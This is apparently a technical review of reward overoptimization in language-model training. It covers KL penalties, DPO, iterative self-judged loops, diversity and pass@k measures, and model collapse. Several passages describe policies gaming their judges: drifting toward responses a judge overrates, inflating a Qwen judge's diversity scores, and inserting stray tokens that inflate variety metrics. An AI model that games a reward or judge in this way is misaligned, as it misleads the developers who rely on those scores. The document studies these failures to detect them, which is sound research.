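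A strong penalty can also block real improvement. When a judge only accepts or rejects, the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor. Accepted right and wrong answers therefore keep the proportions they had in the starting model. This helps if training would otherwise favor the wrong answers, but hurts if training would otherwise remove them. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty weight to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

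### The same hump under DPO

DPO trains no separate reward model, so it might not overoptimize in the same way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use the same preference pairs but different loss functions. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven settings of the penalty weight. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate stood in for gold reward.

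With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with weak penalties often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as KL kept rising. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in $d$ did about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. IPO was the least prone to overoptimization. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and got worse almost immediately, while the largest model deteriorated less. The safe distance can therefore depend on the policy too, although Gao and colleagues found similar peaks for their two policy sizes.

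Since DPO tends to make responses longer, Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version that penalizes length. The penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and KL, and at small KL distances this version did worse than ordinary DPO. The hump remained and may even have got worse, so length was evidently not the only thing the models were exploiting.

They also measured how well a response's length predicted how much training had raised its log-probability. Length was a better predictor in smaller models and, more surprisingly, under tighter KL limits. They hypothesize that a policy that can change only a little learns the simplest features first, and length is one of the simplest. If so, a tight limit reduces the total damage but may make shortcuts a larger share of what the policy learns.

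Within each model size, neither DPO's training loss nor its accuracy at ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

Part of the explanation is that DPO's loss covers only the responses in its pairs. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, with two raters comparing only the first two and disagreeing about which is better. The loss is lowest when training has changed the log-probabilities of those two by the same amount, and it doesn't depend on the third. A policy that splits its probability between the first two therefore has the same loss as one that nearly always gives the third. In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues saw all three methods shift probability to responses that weren't in the training pairs.

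These experiments used a fixed set of pairs. A self-training loop samples new responses in each round, so responses that have become more likely at least reach its judge. Whether that helps depends on how the judge scores them.

### How far a judge's data can take the policy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a better judge, but found no clean rule relating the number of comparisons to the safe distance. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

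Their model treats the quality of responses as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ draws beats the average by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, and selecting it takes about $\log N$ nats. But a judge can select well only among responses that its training data cover, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, no policy within a KL budget of $K$ can gain more than

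$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Up to a KL of about $\log(1+2pM)$, the KL budget limits the gain. Beyond that, the judge's data limit it, and extra distance brings no benefit. With $p = 1$, this threshold is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the useful distance. It raises the maximum gain by only 37%. The theory also leaves the right budget uncertain by a factor of about two, because the strategy that Aouad and colleagues construct to get near the bound can use only about half of the useful distance.

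Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the gold reward and label the pairs. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The evidence for logarithmic growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root.

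The main experiments test how high the peak is, but the rule for where to stop comes from the theory. The theory also explains a plateau but not a fall, because its ideal judge never overrates responses on average. With such a judge, optimizing too hard wastes effort but does no harm. The fall that Gao and colleagues saw requires a judge that overrates unfamiliar responses. The experiments also only selected or reweighted existing responses, and nobody has yet tested the rule by training a policy.

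Still, the dependence on the judge makes sense, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by another route: more distance is desirable with an accurate judge and a trade-off with an inaccurate one. This is bad news for a loop that adds no outside labels, since the policy moves further each round while $M$ stays the same. (A language model acting as judge also knows a lot from pretraining, so the number of comparisons understates what it can judge.)

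### Small steps that add up

In iterative DPO, the latest policy usually becomes the reference model for the next round, so the logged KL restarts from zero and the penalty limits only the change made in that round. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which proposes merging models between rounds, warns that any error in the last policy also becomes part of the next round's starting point.

The factors of $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ by which training reweights responses (with $\beta$ again the penalty weight) accumulate over rounds, as *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) sets out. With a fixed judge, and if each round reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds is

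$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\cdot\text{score}/\beta}$$

So $k$ rounds with a penalty weight of $\beta$ give the same result as a single round with a weight of $\beta/k$.

The toy model by Dandapanthula and colleagues, where the judge overrates the 1% of responses that are bad, shows how misleading the log can be. With a penalty weight of 1, five times the earlier value, and a new reference model each round, the numbers are:

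| Round | Bad responses | KL from previous round | KL from first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.12 | 2.09 |
| 8 | 97% | 0.02 | 4.32 |

No round moves the policy by more than 0.13 nats. The steps get smaller after the fifth round only because few good responses remain to replace, although this looks like a run settling down.

The logged values don't add up to the total distance from the first model. The values from the first five rounds sum to 0.31 nats, but the true distance is 2.09. Adding their square roots and squaring the result, which fits how KL grew in Gao and colleagues' runs, gives 1.35 nats, which is still too low. The only reliable way to measure the distance is to keep a copy of the first model and use it to compute the probabilities of the current policy's responses.

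Repeated rounds are less dangerous when each one uses a new reward model. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds raises the final gold reward by $\beta d\log k$ compared with a single round. By their formula, the gold reward also peaks at $k$ times the distance. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, new labels made larger distances safer, though with diminishing returns.

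Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the starting model as the reference throughout, as *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) does over several rounds of self-judged training. But a fixed reference can also limit real improvement.

### Large moves that were real improvements

The best example is *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight stages on about 136,000 math, coding, science, logic and instruction-following tasks, nearly all with answers that a program could check. As the policy moved away from its reference model, the KL penalty increasingly dominated the loss and the policy updates shrank, so the team reset the reference to a recent version of the policy several times, mostly when validation scores fell or stopped rising.

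Training after the resets brought further gains. By the end, average scores were 14.7% higher in math, 13.9% higher in coding and 54.8% higher on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning the answer format, since the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag. The report doesn't give the total distance from the starting model, so it can't be used to set a safe limit in nats. But an alarm that treated continued movement as exploitation would have stopped a run that was still improving.

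Outside evidence made the resets reasonable. The rewards came mostly from checks that are hard to exploit, and the validation scores showed whether the latest policy was worth building on. In a self-judging loop without such checks, resetting the reference whenever KL gets large would only remove a warning of possible exploitation.

### Calibrating a threshold

A KL of 5 nats can thus accompany a large improvement, no improvement or a collapse in quality. To set a useful KL threshold, developers need gold labels from the same task, with the same judge, training method and policy. They can let a pilot run continue past its peak quality, grade several checkpoints using human raters or an answer key, and note the distance at which quality stopped rising. In later runs, they can check more closely once the policy reaches that distance. They need to recalibrate if the judge or response length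 changes.

Gao's formulas suggest a way to estimate the peak before reaching it. Dividing the best-of-n gain by $d$ gives $\alpha - \beta d$, which is linear in $d$, so two graded points are enough to estimate both constants. For reinforcement learning, the same ratio is linear in $\log d$. In the worked example, gains of 0.64 at $n = 4$ and 0.90 at $n = 16$ correctly predict a peak at 4 nats. But if grading noise turned that 0.90 into 0.95, the predicted peak would move to 7 nats. The forecast is therefore too imprecise to set how long to train without grading, though it is good enough for deciding when to grade again.

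A sudden jump in KL is informative even without a calibrated threshold, because ordinary training tends to change the policy smoothly. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ rose in nearly a straight line. A sharp upward bend means the policy has started producing responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability. In majority-vote training, KL jumped this way as accuracy collapsed, and in some of NVIDIA's runs it spiked just as improvement levelled off.

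The jump shows when something changed, but not whether the change was bad. New training data, a longer response limit or a newly learned answer format could also cause a jump, as could a few extreme samples under Schulman's formula. A gradual exploit, like the one in the toy model, may not cause one. The quickest way to check a jump is to read the responses with the highest log ratios, since they contributed most to it, and then grade fresh samples from the model just before and just after the jump.

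## Does falling output diversity signal exploitation?

Responses that grow more alike can be a sign of exploitation. The policy that answered 1 to every math problem, for example, had lost almost all its variety. But a policy that has learned the right answer should repeat it too. Suppose a model picks between two answers with equal probability, and training raises the probability of one to 95%. The entropy of its answers falls from 0.69 to 0.20 nats, whether that answer is right or wrong. Diversity often falls even when the reward comes from an answer key and there is no judge to exploit, so developers can't tell much from a fall without knowing how accuracy changed.

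### What each measure misses

Token entropy is the diversity measure that takes the least compute. At each position, the policy assigns a probability $p(v)$ to every possible next token $v$. The entropy at that position is $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which is then averaged over the response. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that token entropy closely tracks how varied the responses are. But it doesn't distinguish a choice between two synonyms from a choice between two methods.

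Distinct n-grams are the different sequences of $n$ words in a set of responses, usually counted as a share of all such sequences. Paraphrasing raises this share without adding any ideas. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. On story prompts, the final reasoning model used more varied words than the base model but told more similar stories. The length-adjusted n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the reasoning model, while the diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

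That score for meaning was an embedding spread. A neural network turns each response into a vector, and the spread is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between pairs. Responses to the same prompt are similar anyway, so the number needs a baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' responses to open-ended prompts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas about the same prompt still exceeded 0.8, the original paper's threshold for convergence. The original paper's pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the homogeneity is probably real. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which includes human answers for comparison, reports the same effect for 23 models in 13 languages.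 For a training run, the natural baseline is the policy's own spread at the start of the loop.

Counting distinct solutions comes closest to measuring what developers care about. If a share $p_i$ of responses uses solution $i$, the effective number of solutions is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$. Four equally common solutions give 4, but if one accounts for 97% of responses and the others for 1% each, the result is about 1.2. The result depends on which responses are grouped as the same solution. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. The effective number of comparisons was 6.2, but it fell to 1.9 when they left out responses that didn't commit to a single metaphor.

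A policy can also learn to exploit the judge that scores its diversity. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) describes policies trained with a reward for using varied approaches, as scored by a Qwen judge. The Qwen judge's diversity scores were higher than an independent GPT judge's for these policies, but lower for policies trained without this reward. The GPT judge scored the policies trained with the diversity reward as less varied than those rewarded for quality alone.

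### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ samples, and pass@1 is its ordinary accuracy. If $c$ of $n$ samples for a problem are correct, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ samples picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct samples out of 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@4 is 45%.

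Suppose a test has 50 easy problems, which the starting model solves in 60% of samples, and 50 hard ones, which it solves in 5%. Training raises the rate to 95% on the easy problems and to 20% on 40 of the hard ones. On each of the other 10, the model settles on a wrong answer and never solves the problem again.

| Samples ($k$) | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 55.5% |
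| 4 | 58.0% | 73.6% |
| 16 | 78.0% | 88.9% |
| 64 | 98.1% | 90.0% |

The starting model overtakes the trained one at about 32 samples. Average accuracy on the hard problems still rose from 5% to 16%, so the average doesn't show that the trained model lost ten problems.

Something similar happens in practice, though less often than published charts suggest. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tested nine public models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and that result did not survive a correction for multiple tests. Limits on response length distorted many comparisons because unfinished responses count as wrong. In one comparison, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the starting model hit the limit in 30.6% of its responses and the trained model in 12.2%.

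On 1,060 new problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, two 1.5-billion-parameter models showed crossovers, but two 7-billion-parameter models did not. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems where the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, while solve rates on other hard problems rose severalfold. For example, one starting model solved each of two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one problem 105 times and the other zero times.

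*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) also traces the losses to problems the starting model rarely solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time and training draws eight samples, about 92% of those groups contain no correct answer to reinforce, while updates from other problems keep changing the policy. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which problems share strategies. It proves that in this model, once strategies specialize, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem.

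But pass@k doesn't have to fall. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model trained to write program specifications solved 96.3% of problems within 256 samples, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports gains at every $k$ up to 32, although Yang's own training runs fell behind their starting model only at around 200 samples.

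Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. On a question with five options, random guessing has a 97% chance of finding the right one within 16 samples. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an answer only if the reasoning is correct too. By this stricter count, the trained model kept a clear lead over the starting model on a recent contest, so some of the starting model's apparent breadth came from right answers with flawed reasoning.

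### Why entropy falls during ordinary learning

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* attributes the usual fall in entropy to the covariance between a token's probability and its reward. If the tokens that the policy already favors also tend to earn above-average rewards, training makes them even more likely, and entropy falls. If the policy favors a wrong answer, correcting it raises entropy at first. With two possible answers, raising the probability of the right one from 10% to 50% increases entropy from 0.33 to 0.69 nats. Entropy falls only once the right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one.

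The same paper fits accuracy $R$ to entropy $H$ with $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$, which implies that accuracy rises only as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b-a$ at zero entropy. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy can rise without that fall in entropy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen math model on true answers and added a bonus that kept entropy near its starting value. Its accuracy on AIME kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and accuracy levelled off early.

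Entropy also had no consistent relationship with accuracy across tests. Its rank correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a coding test to 0.63 on an instruction-following test, and it was close to zero on most of the math tests. Training settings affect entropy too. The algorithm limits how far one update can raise a token's probability, and loosening that limit from 20% to 28% made entropy rise instead of collapse. A change in entropy after a change of settings may therefore have nothing to do with exploitation.

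They also found that training raised the probability the model gave to both correct and incorrect responses and narrowed the difference between them. This effect was stronger in runs where entropy fell further. If a loop uses the model's own confidence to judge its responses, falling entropy may mean that confidence is becoming a less reliable way to tell correct responses from incorrect ones.

### Self-improvement reversal

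Wu, Li and Liu (2024) showed early on, in *Progress or Regress?*, that accuracy and diversity can move in opposite directions. They ran three kinds of loop on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. One fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, another used DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and the third alternated between the two. Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off or fell slightly. For Mistral, the alternating loop raised accuracy on GSM8K from 61.8% to 72.8%.

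The team then sampled 50 solutions per problem from the Mistral models. Distinct n-grams, embedding spread and the variety of equations all declined over the rounds, among both correct and incorrect solutions. A solution counted as correct if it matched the dataset's answer, so diversity fell without the models exploiting a judge.

Wu and colleagues also retried the first model on problems that it had missed but later models solved. Given 64 samples per problem, it solved nearly all of them. They conclude that the loops mostly taught the model to select correct answers it could already produce. The evidence is weaker for CommonsenseQA, one of their four datasets, because its questions have five options and 64 random guesses would almost always include the correct one.

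Wu and colleagues tested the GSM8K-trained models on MATH algebra problems and found that the fine-tuning and alternating loops had made transfer worse. DPO had improved overall accuracy but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels, which is the difference in accuracy divided by accuracy on the easiest level. This gap can widen even if both levels improve. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on easy problems and from 10% to 12% on hard ones, the relative gap grows from 75% to 80%. Wu and colleagues suggest that lost diversity caused the poor transfer, but they didn't test this by preserving diversity, and repeated training on one narrow dataset could also explain it.

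### Fewer errors, fewer methods or one favorite style

A fall in total diversity is easier to interpret after separating correct from incorrect responses. Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding spread over all 16 responses to each prompt, then over the correct ones alone. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% of the fall remained among correct responses, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On math, 57% to 64% remained, and on an instruction-following test 83%. (The comparison isn't exact, since a better model also has correct responses to harder prompts.)

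The choice of baseline also affects which training stage appears to reduce diversity. One line of Olmo models lost 62% of the base model's diversity when it was trained on other models' reasoning, before any preference training or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then restored a little of it. Comparing the final model only with the base model would have made the later training look responsible for the loss.

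Even among correct responses, lower diversity can be an improvement. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had learned to reason both forward and backward but chose between the two at random. Reinforcement learning trained it to use the method that suited each type of problem, and accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models that could use only one method levelled off at about 50% to 60% on the harder problems.

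Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, show what a costlier narrowing looks like. They used Countdown because a program can list every valid solution. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with these results on held-out puzzles:

| | Step 50 | Step 150 | Step 275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 5.1% | 32.3% | 28.5% |
| Pass@256 | 59.6% | 45.7% | 38.5% |
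| Share of valid solutions found in 320 samples | 33.7% | 15.2% | 11.1% |

The model could still carry out the missing solutions but had stopped starting them. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation of a missing solution, the share of attempts that completed it rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Blending some of the late model's layers with those from step 50 recovered 37% more solutions without lowering pass@1.

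Training can also add solution routes while narrowing the overall range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a route that did not appear in the starting model's 16 samples. A larger sample from the starting model might have contained some of those routes.

Convergence on a judge's favorite style is harder to identify, because stories and essays have no answer key. The final Olmo models produced an effective 2.6 distinct stories per prompt, down from 6.9, and GPT-4.1-mini preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The stories may well be better, but one of the two final models was trained partly on preferences from GPT judges, so GPT-4.1-mini may favor the same style that training rewarded.

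*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a clearer case of exploitation in story writing. Training on rubric scores raised a repetition score from 11.5 to 13.6. Models trained directly on their own verdicts also inserted stray non-English tokens into their stories, which would count as extra variety in a measure of distinct n-grams.

### More variety but less learning

Diversity can also stay high when a model is learning little, because a model that has memorized an answer can write almost any reasoning before it. In Rahman and colleagues' training runs on eight math problems, Llama gained less than Qwen on held-out tests, but its responses to the training problems stayed more varied.

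To measure diversity, they sampled 16 responses per problem and had GPT-4o judge whether pairs of responses used different strategies. A program sorted the responses into $K$ groups and computed

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{N_{\text{eff}} - 1}{K - 1}$$

where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of groups. This score measures how evenly the responses are spread over the groups, not how many groups there are. Two equally common strategies score 1, as do eight. If one of eight strategies accounts for nine responses and the others for one each, the score is only 0.52. Llama's higher score therefore doesn't establish that it used more strategies.

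Faithfulness was measured by whether the written reasoning supported the final answer, right or wrong. OpenAI's o3 labelled a response *aligned* if the reasoning coherently justified the answer, *partially aligned* if it had substantial gaps, and *misaligned* if it contradicted the answer or the answer looked like a lucky guess. At selected checkpoints, o3 labelled 16 responses to each of eight training problems.

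The aligned share clearly separated Llama from Qwen on math but did not separate the models well on science and graph problems. Diversity among aligned responses only matched held-out results in all three subjects, and by that measure Llama's advantage on math disappeared. Each subject included only two or three models, so this is more a pattern to test than a reliable predictor. Stronger support comes from the experiment in which fine-tuning Llama on worked reasoning both raised its aligned share and improved its results.

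Two other AI judges agreed reasonably well with o3's labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.75 and 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but that check used a small set of responses from a Qwen model and none from Llama. An aligned response also shows only that the written reasoning supports the answer, and the model may not have relied on that reasoning to reach it.

### When a fall is evidence

The second measurement that a fall in diversity needs most is accuracy on held-out problems, computed from the same samples.

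| Diversity | Held-out accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls overall but not among correct responses | Rises | The policy makes fewer errors |
| Falls among correct responses too | Rises | The policy has settled on fewer methods; pass@k shows whether it has lost problems |
| Falls overall | Flat or falling while the judge's score rises | Exploitation, or convergence on wrong answers the judge accepts |

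For open-ended writing, blind human ratings have to replace the answer key. Comparing responses to unrelated prompts also helps, because a good response to one prompt rarely suits another. If these responses grow more alike, the policy has probably adopted a template. Reading a few dozen of them should show whether the template is just a harmless format.

Steady diversity does not rule out exploitation. If a policy adds one phrase that the judge overrates, but its answers otherwise stay varied, any of these measures will barely change.

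## What do studies of model collapse add?

A model trained on its own outputs can get worse even if no judge selects which outputs it trains on. Each generation learns from a finite sample of the previous generation's outputs. That sample misses some rare cases, so the new model can't learn them. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety model collapse. Adding a judge can stop the decline, but it also pulls the model toward whatever the judge accepts.

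### Rare cases disappear first

Suppose a word appears once in a corpus of a million words, and a model that has learned every word's exact frequency writes a new corpus of the same size. The new corpus has about a 37% chance of lacking the word, in which case a model fitted to it will give the word zero probability and the word will be permanently lost. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) derives a formula for a word's chance of surviving many generations of this process. A word that appeared once has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, a word that appeared ten times has an 82% chance, and a word that appeared 100 times is almost certain to survive.

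The same thing happens to the spread of a bell curve. Fit a mean and variance to $n$ samples by maximum likelihood, draw $n$ new samples from the fitted curve, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean. Because the sample mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, this estimate is slightly too small on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\,\sigma_t^2$$

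With $n = 100$, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, so 100 generations leave $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant across generations. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance in each run still collapses to zero. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in a typical run, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant. With $n = 100$, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations.

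Suresh and colleagues show that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to $n$, the number of samples per generation. With millions of samples, sampling error alone would take a very long time to do much damage, at least in models this simple.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues ran the founding experiment on language models. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then had it generate a 64-token continuation of each 64-token passage. Each later generation was trained on the previous one's continuations. They measured each generation's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real text reduced perplexity from 115 to 34, and later generations lost part of that gain. By the ninth generation, the model continued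 a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

In a second version, each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. These models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

Sampling error is probably not the only cause of the decline. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations instead of sampling at random. *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method would overrepresent common text even if the model were perfect.

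Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old training data with adding to it. They trained small language models from scratch, using children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the real data. In some runs, each generation's stories replaced the previous dataset. In others, they were added to everything collected so far. Test loss rose over the generations when data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. The larger dataset was not the main reason, because test loss still rose, though more slowly, with purely synthetic datasets of the same size. It also rose faster when the models sampled at a low temperature, which favors likely text.

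Linear regression shows why keeping the data helps. Let $E_1$ be the test error of the first model, which learns only from real data. After $k$ generations, the errors are

$$E_{\text{replace}} = k\,E_1 \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1$$

When data accumulate, generation $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the dataset, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error as it would under replacement. After 100 generations, replacing the data multiplies the error by 100, while accumulating them multiplies it by 1.63. Discarding the old data but generating $i$ times as much new data in generation $i$ multiplies the error by about 5.2, and the error keeps growing.

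The two papers reach different conclusions mainly because Shumailov and colleagues discard most or all of the original data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues keep all of it. They also judge collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a loop avoids collapse if its error stays bounded, which in their regression allows an error up to 64% above the first model's. Their image models still got slowly worse when data accumulated. The survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result that uses a stricter standard, whether the model keeps improving as its dataset grows, and finds that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop that improvement. This is compatible with a bounded error, since a model can stop improving without getting worse.

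### Selection turns copying into optimization

These loops copy whatever the model produces. If someone chooses which outputs to keep, the same procedure starts to optimize for that person's preferences, as Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove. In their setup, the model produces $K$ candidates, a curator picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The chance of picking candidate $x$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is the curator's hidden reward. With many candidates, one round gives

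$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

This is the optimal update for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1. The factors accumulate over rounds, as in iterative DPO. The training step needs no reward values or rejected examples because the selection contains all the information about the curator's preferences.

For example, suppose 10% of a model's responses use a certain style. The curator sees two responses at a time and picks one. When only one of them uses the style, the curator picks it three times out of four. A share of $x$ then becomes $1.5x - 0.5x^2$ after a round of training. The share rises from 10% to 51% in five rounds and to 95% in ten, whether or not the style makes the responses better.

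Ferbach and colleagues show that, in the limit, only the highest-reward responses among those the starting model could already produce survive. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the variance of $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, so progress can slow as the outputs become equally good by the curator's standards.

They also tested this on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the generator produced almost nothing but airplanes after ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction for each image. That reward doesn't explicitly favor any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven.

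Adding real images kept the mix roughly even while the average reward still rose and then levelled off. In the style example, if two thirds of each round's training data come from the original distribution, the share settles at about 13% instead of approaching 100%. The real data limit how far the model can move but don't correct the curator's preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect a model when an attacker had corrupted the curator's choices.

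### Where a biased verifier leads

In October 2025, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out how selection can first help a model and later harm it. Their model is a linear regression with true coefficients $\theta^*$. The current model generates data points, an outside verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model learns only from the accepted points. The verifier accepts a point $(x, y)$ if

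$$|\,y - x^\top\theta_c\,| \;\le\; r\,\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the verifier's estimate of the coefficients, which the paper calls the knowledge center. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^*$ is the verifier's bias, $r$ sets how strict the verifier is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for ordinary noise.

The short-term gain comes from a trade-off between variance and bias. The first model has seen only a little real data, so its estimates are noisy. Rejecting implausible points reduces that noise, but it also pulls the estimates toward the verifier's. For one direction in the data, and leaving out smaller terms, the squared error changes in one round as follows (in units of the noise variance):

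$$\frac{1}{\mu^2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{m^2}{\mu^2} + \frac{m}{n_1} + b^2$$

The quantity $\mu^2$ grows with the amount of real data, $m$ is a factor below 1 that measures how much filtering reduces the noise, $n_1$ is the number of accepted points, and $b$ comes from the verifier's bias. With an initial error of 0.01, $m = 0.7$ and 1,000 accepted points, the error falls to 0.0056 if the verifier is unbiased. If $b$ is 0.1, the error rises to 0.0156, and no amount of synthetic data can bring it below 0.0149.

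Over many rounds, the verifier's pull adds up. Let $D_k$ be the expected squared distance between the model's coefficients and the verifier's center after $k$ rounds. Yi and colleagues prove that

$$D_k \;\le\; \rho^{2k} D_0 + p\,\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{n_{k-1}} + \frac{\rho^3}{n_{k-2}} + \dots + \frac{\rho^{2k-1}}{n_0}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is below 1, $p$ is the number of coefficients, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $n_j$ is the number of accepted points per direction in each round. The first term shrinks exponentially. The second goes to zero if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The model therefore ends up at $\theta_c$, wherever that is. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

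In the following invented example, a model estimates one coefficient whose true value is 10. Its estimate starts at 6, the verifier's center is 11, and each round moves the estimate 30% of the remaining distance to that center.

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from verifier | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 8.55 | 2.45 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 9.80 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 10.41 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
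| 10 | 10.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Limit | 11.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

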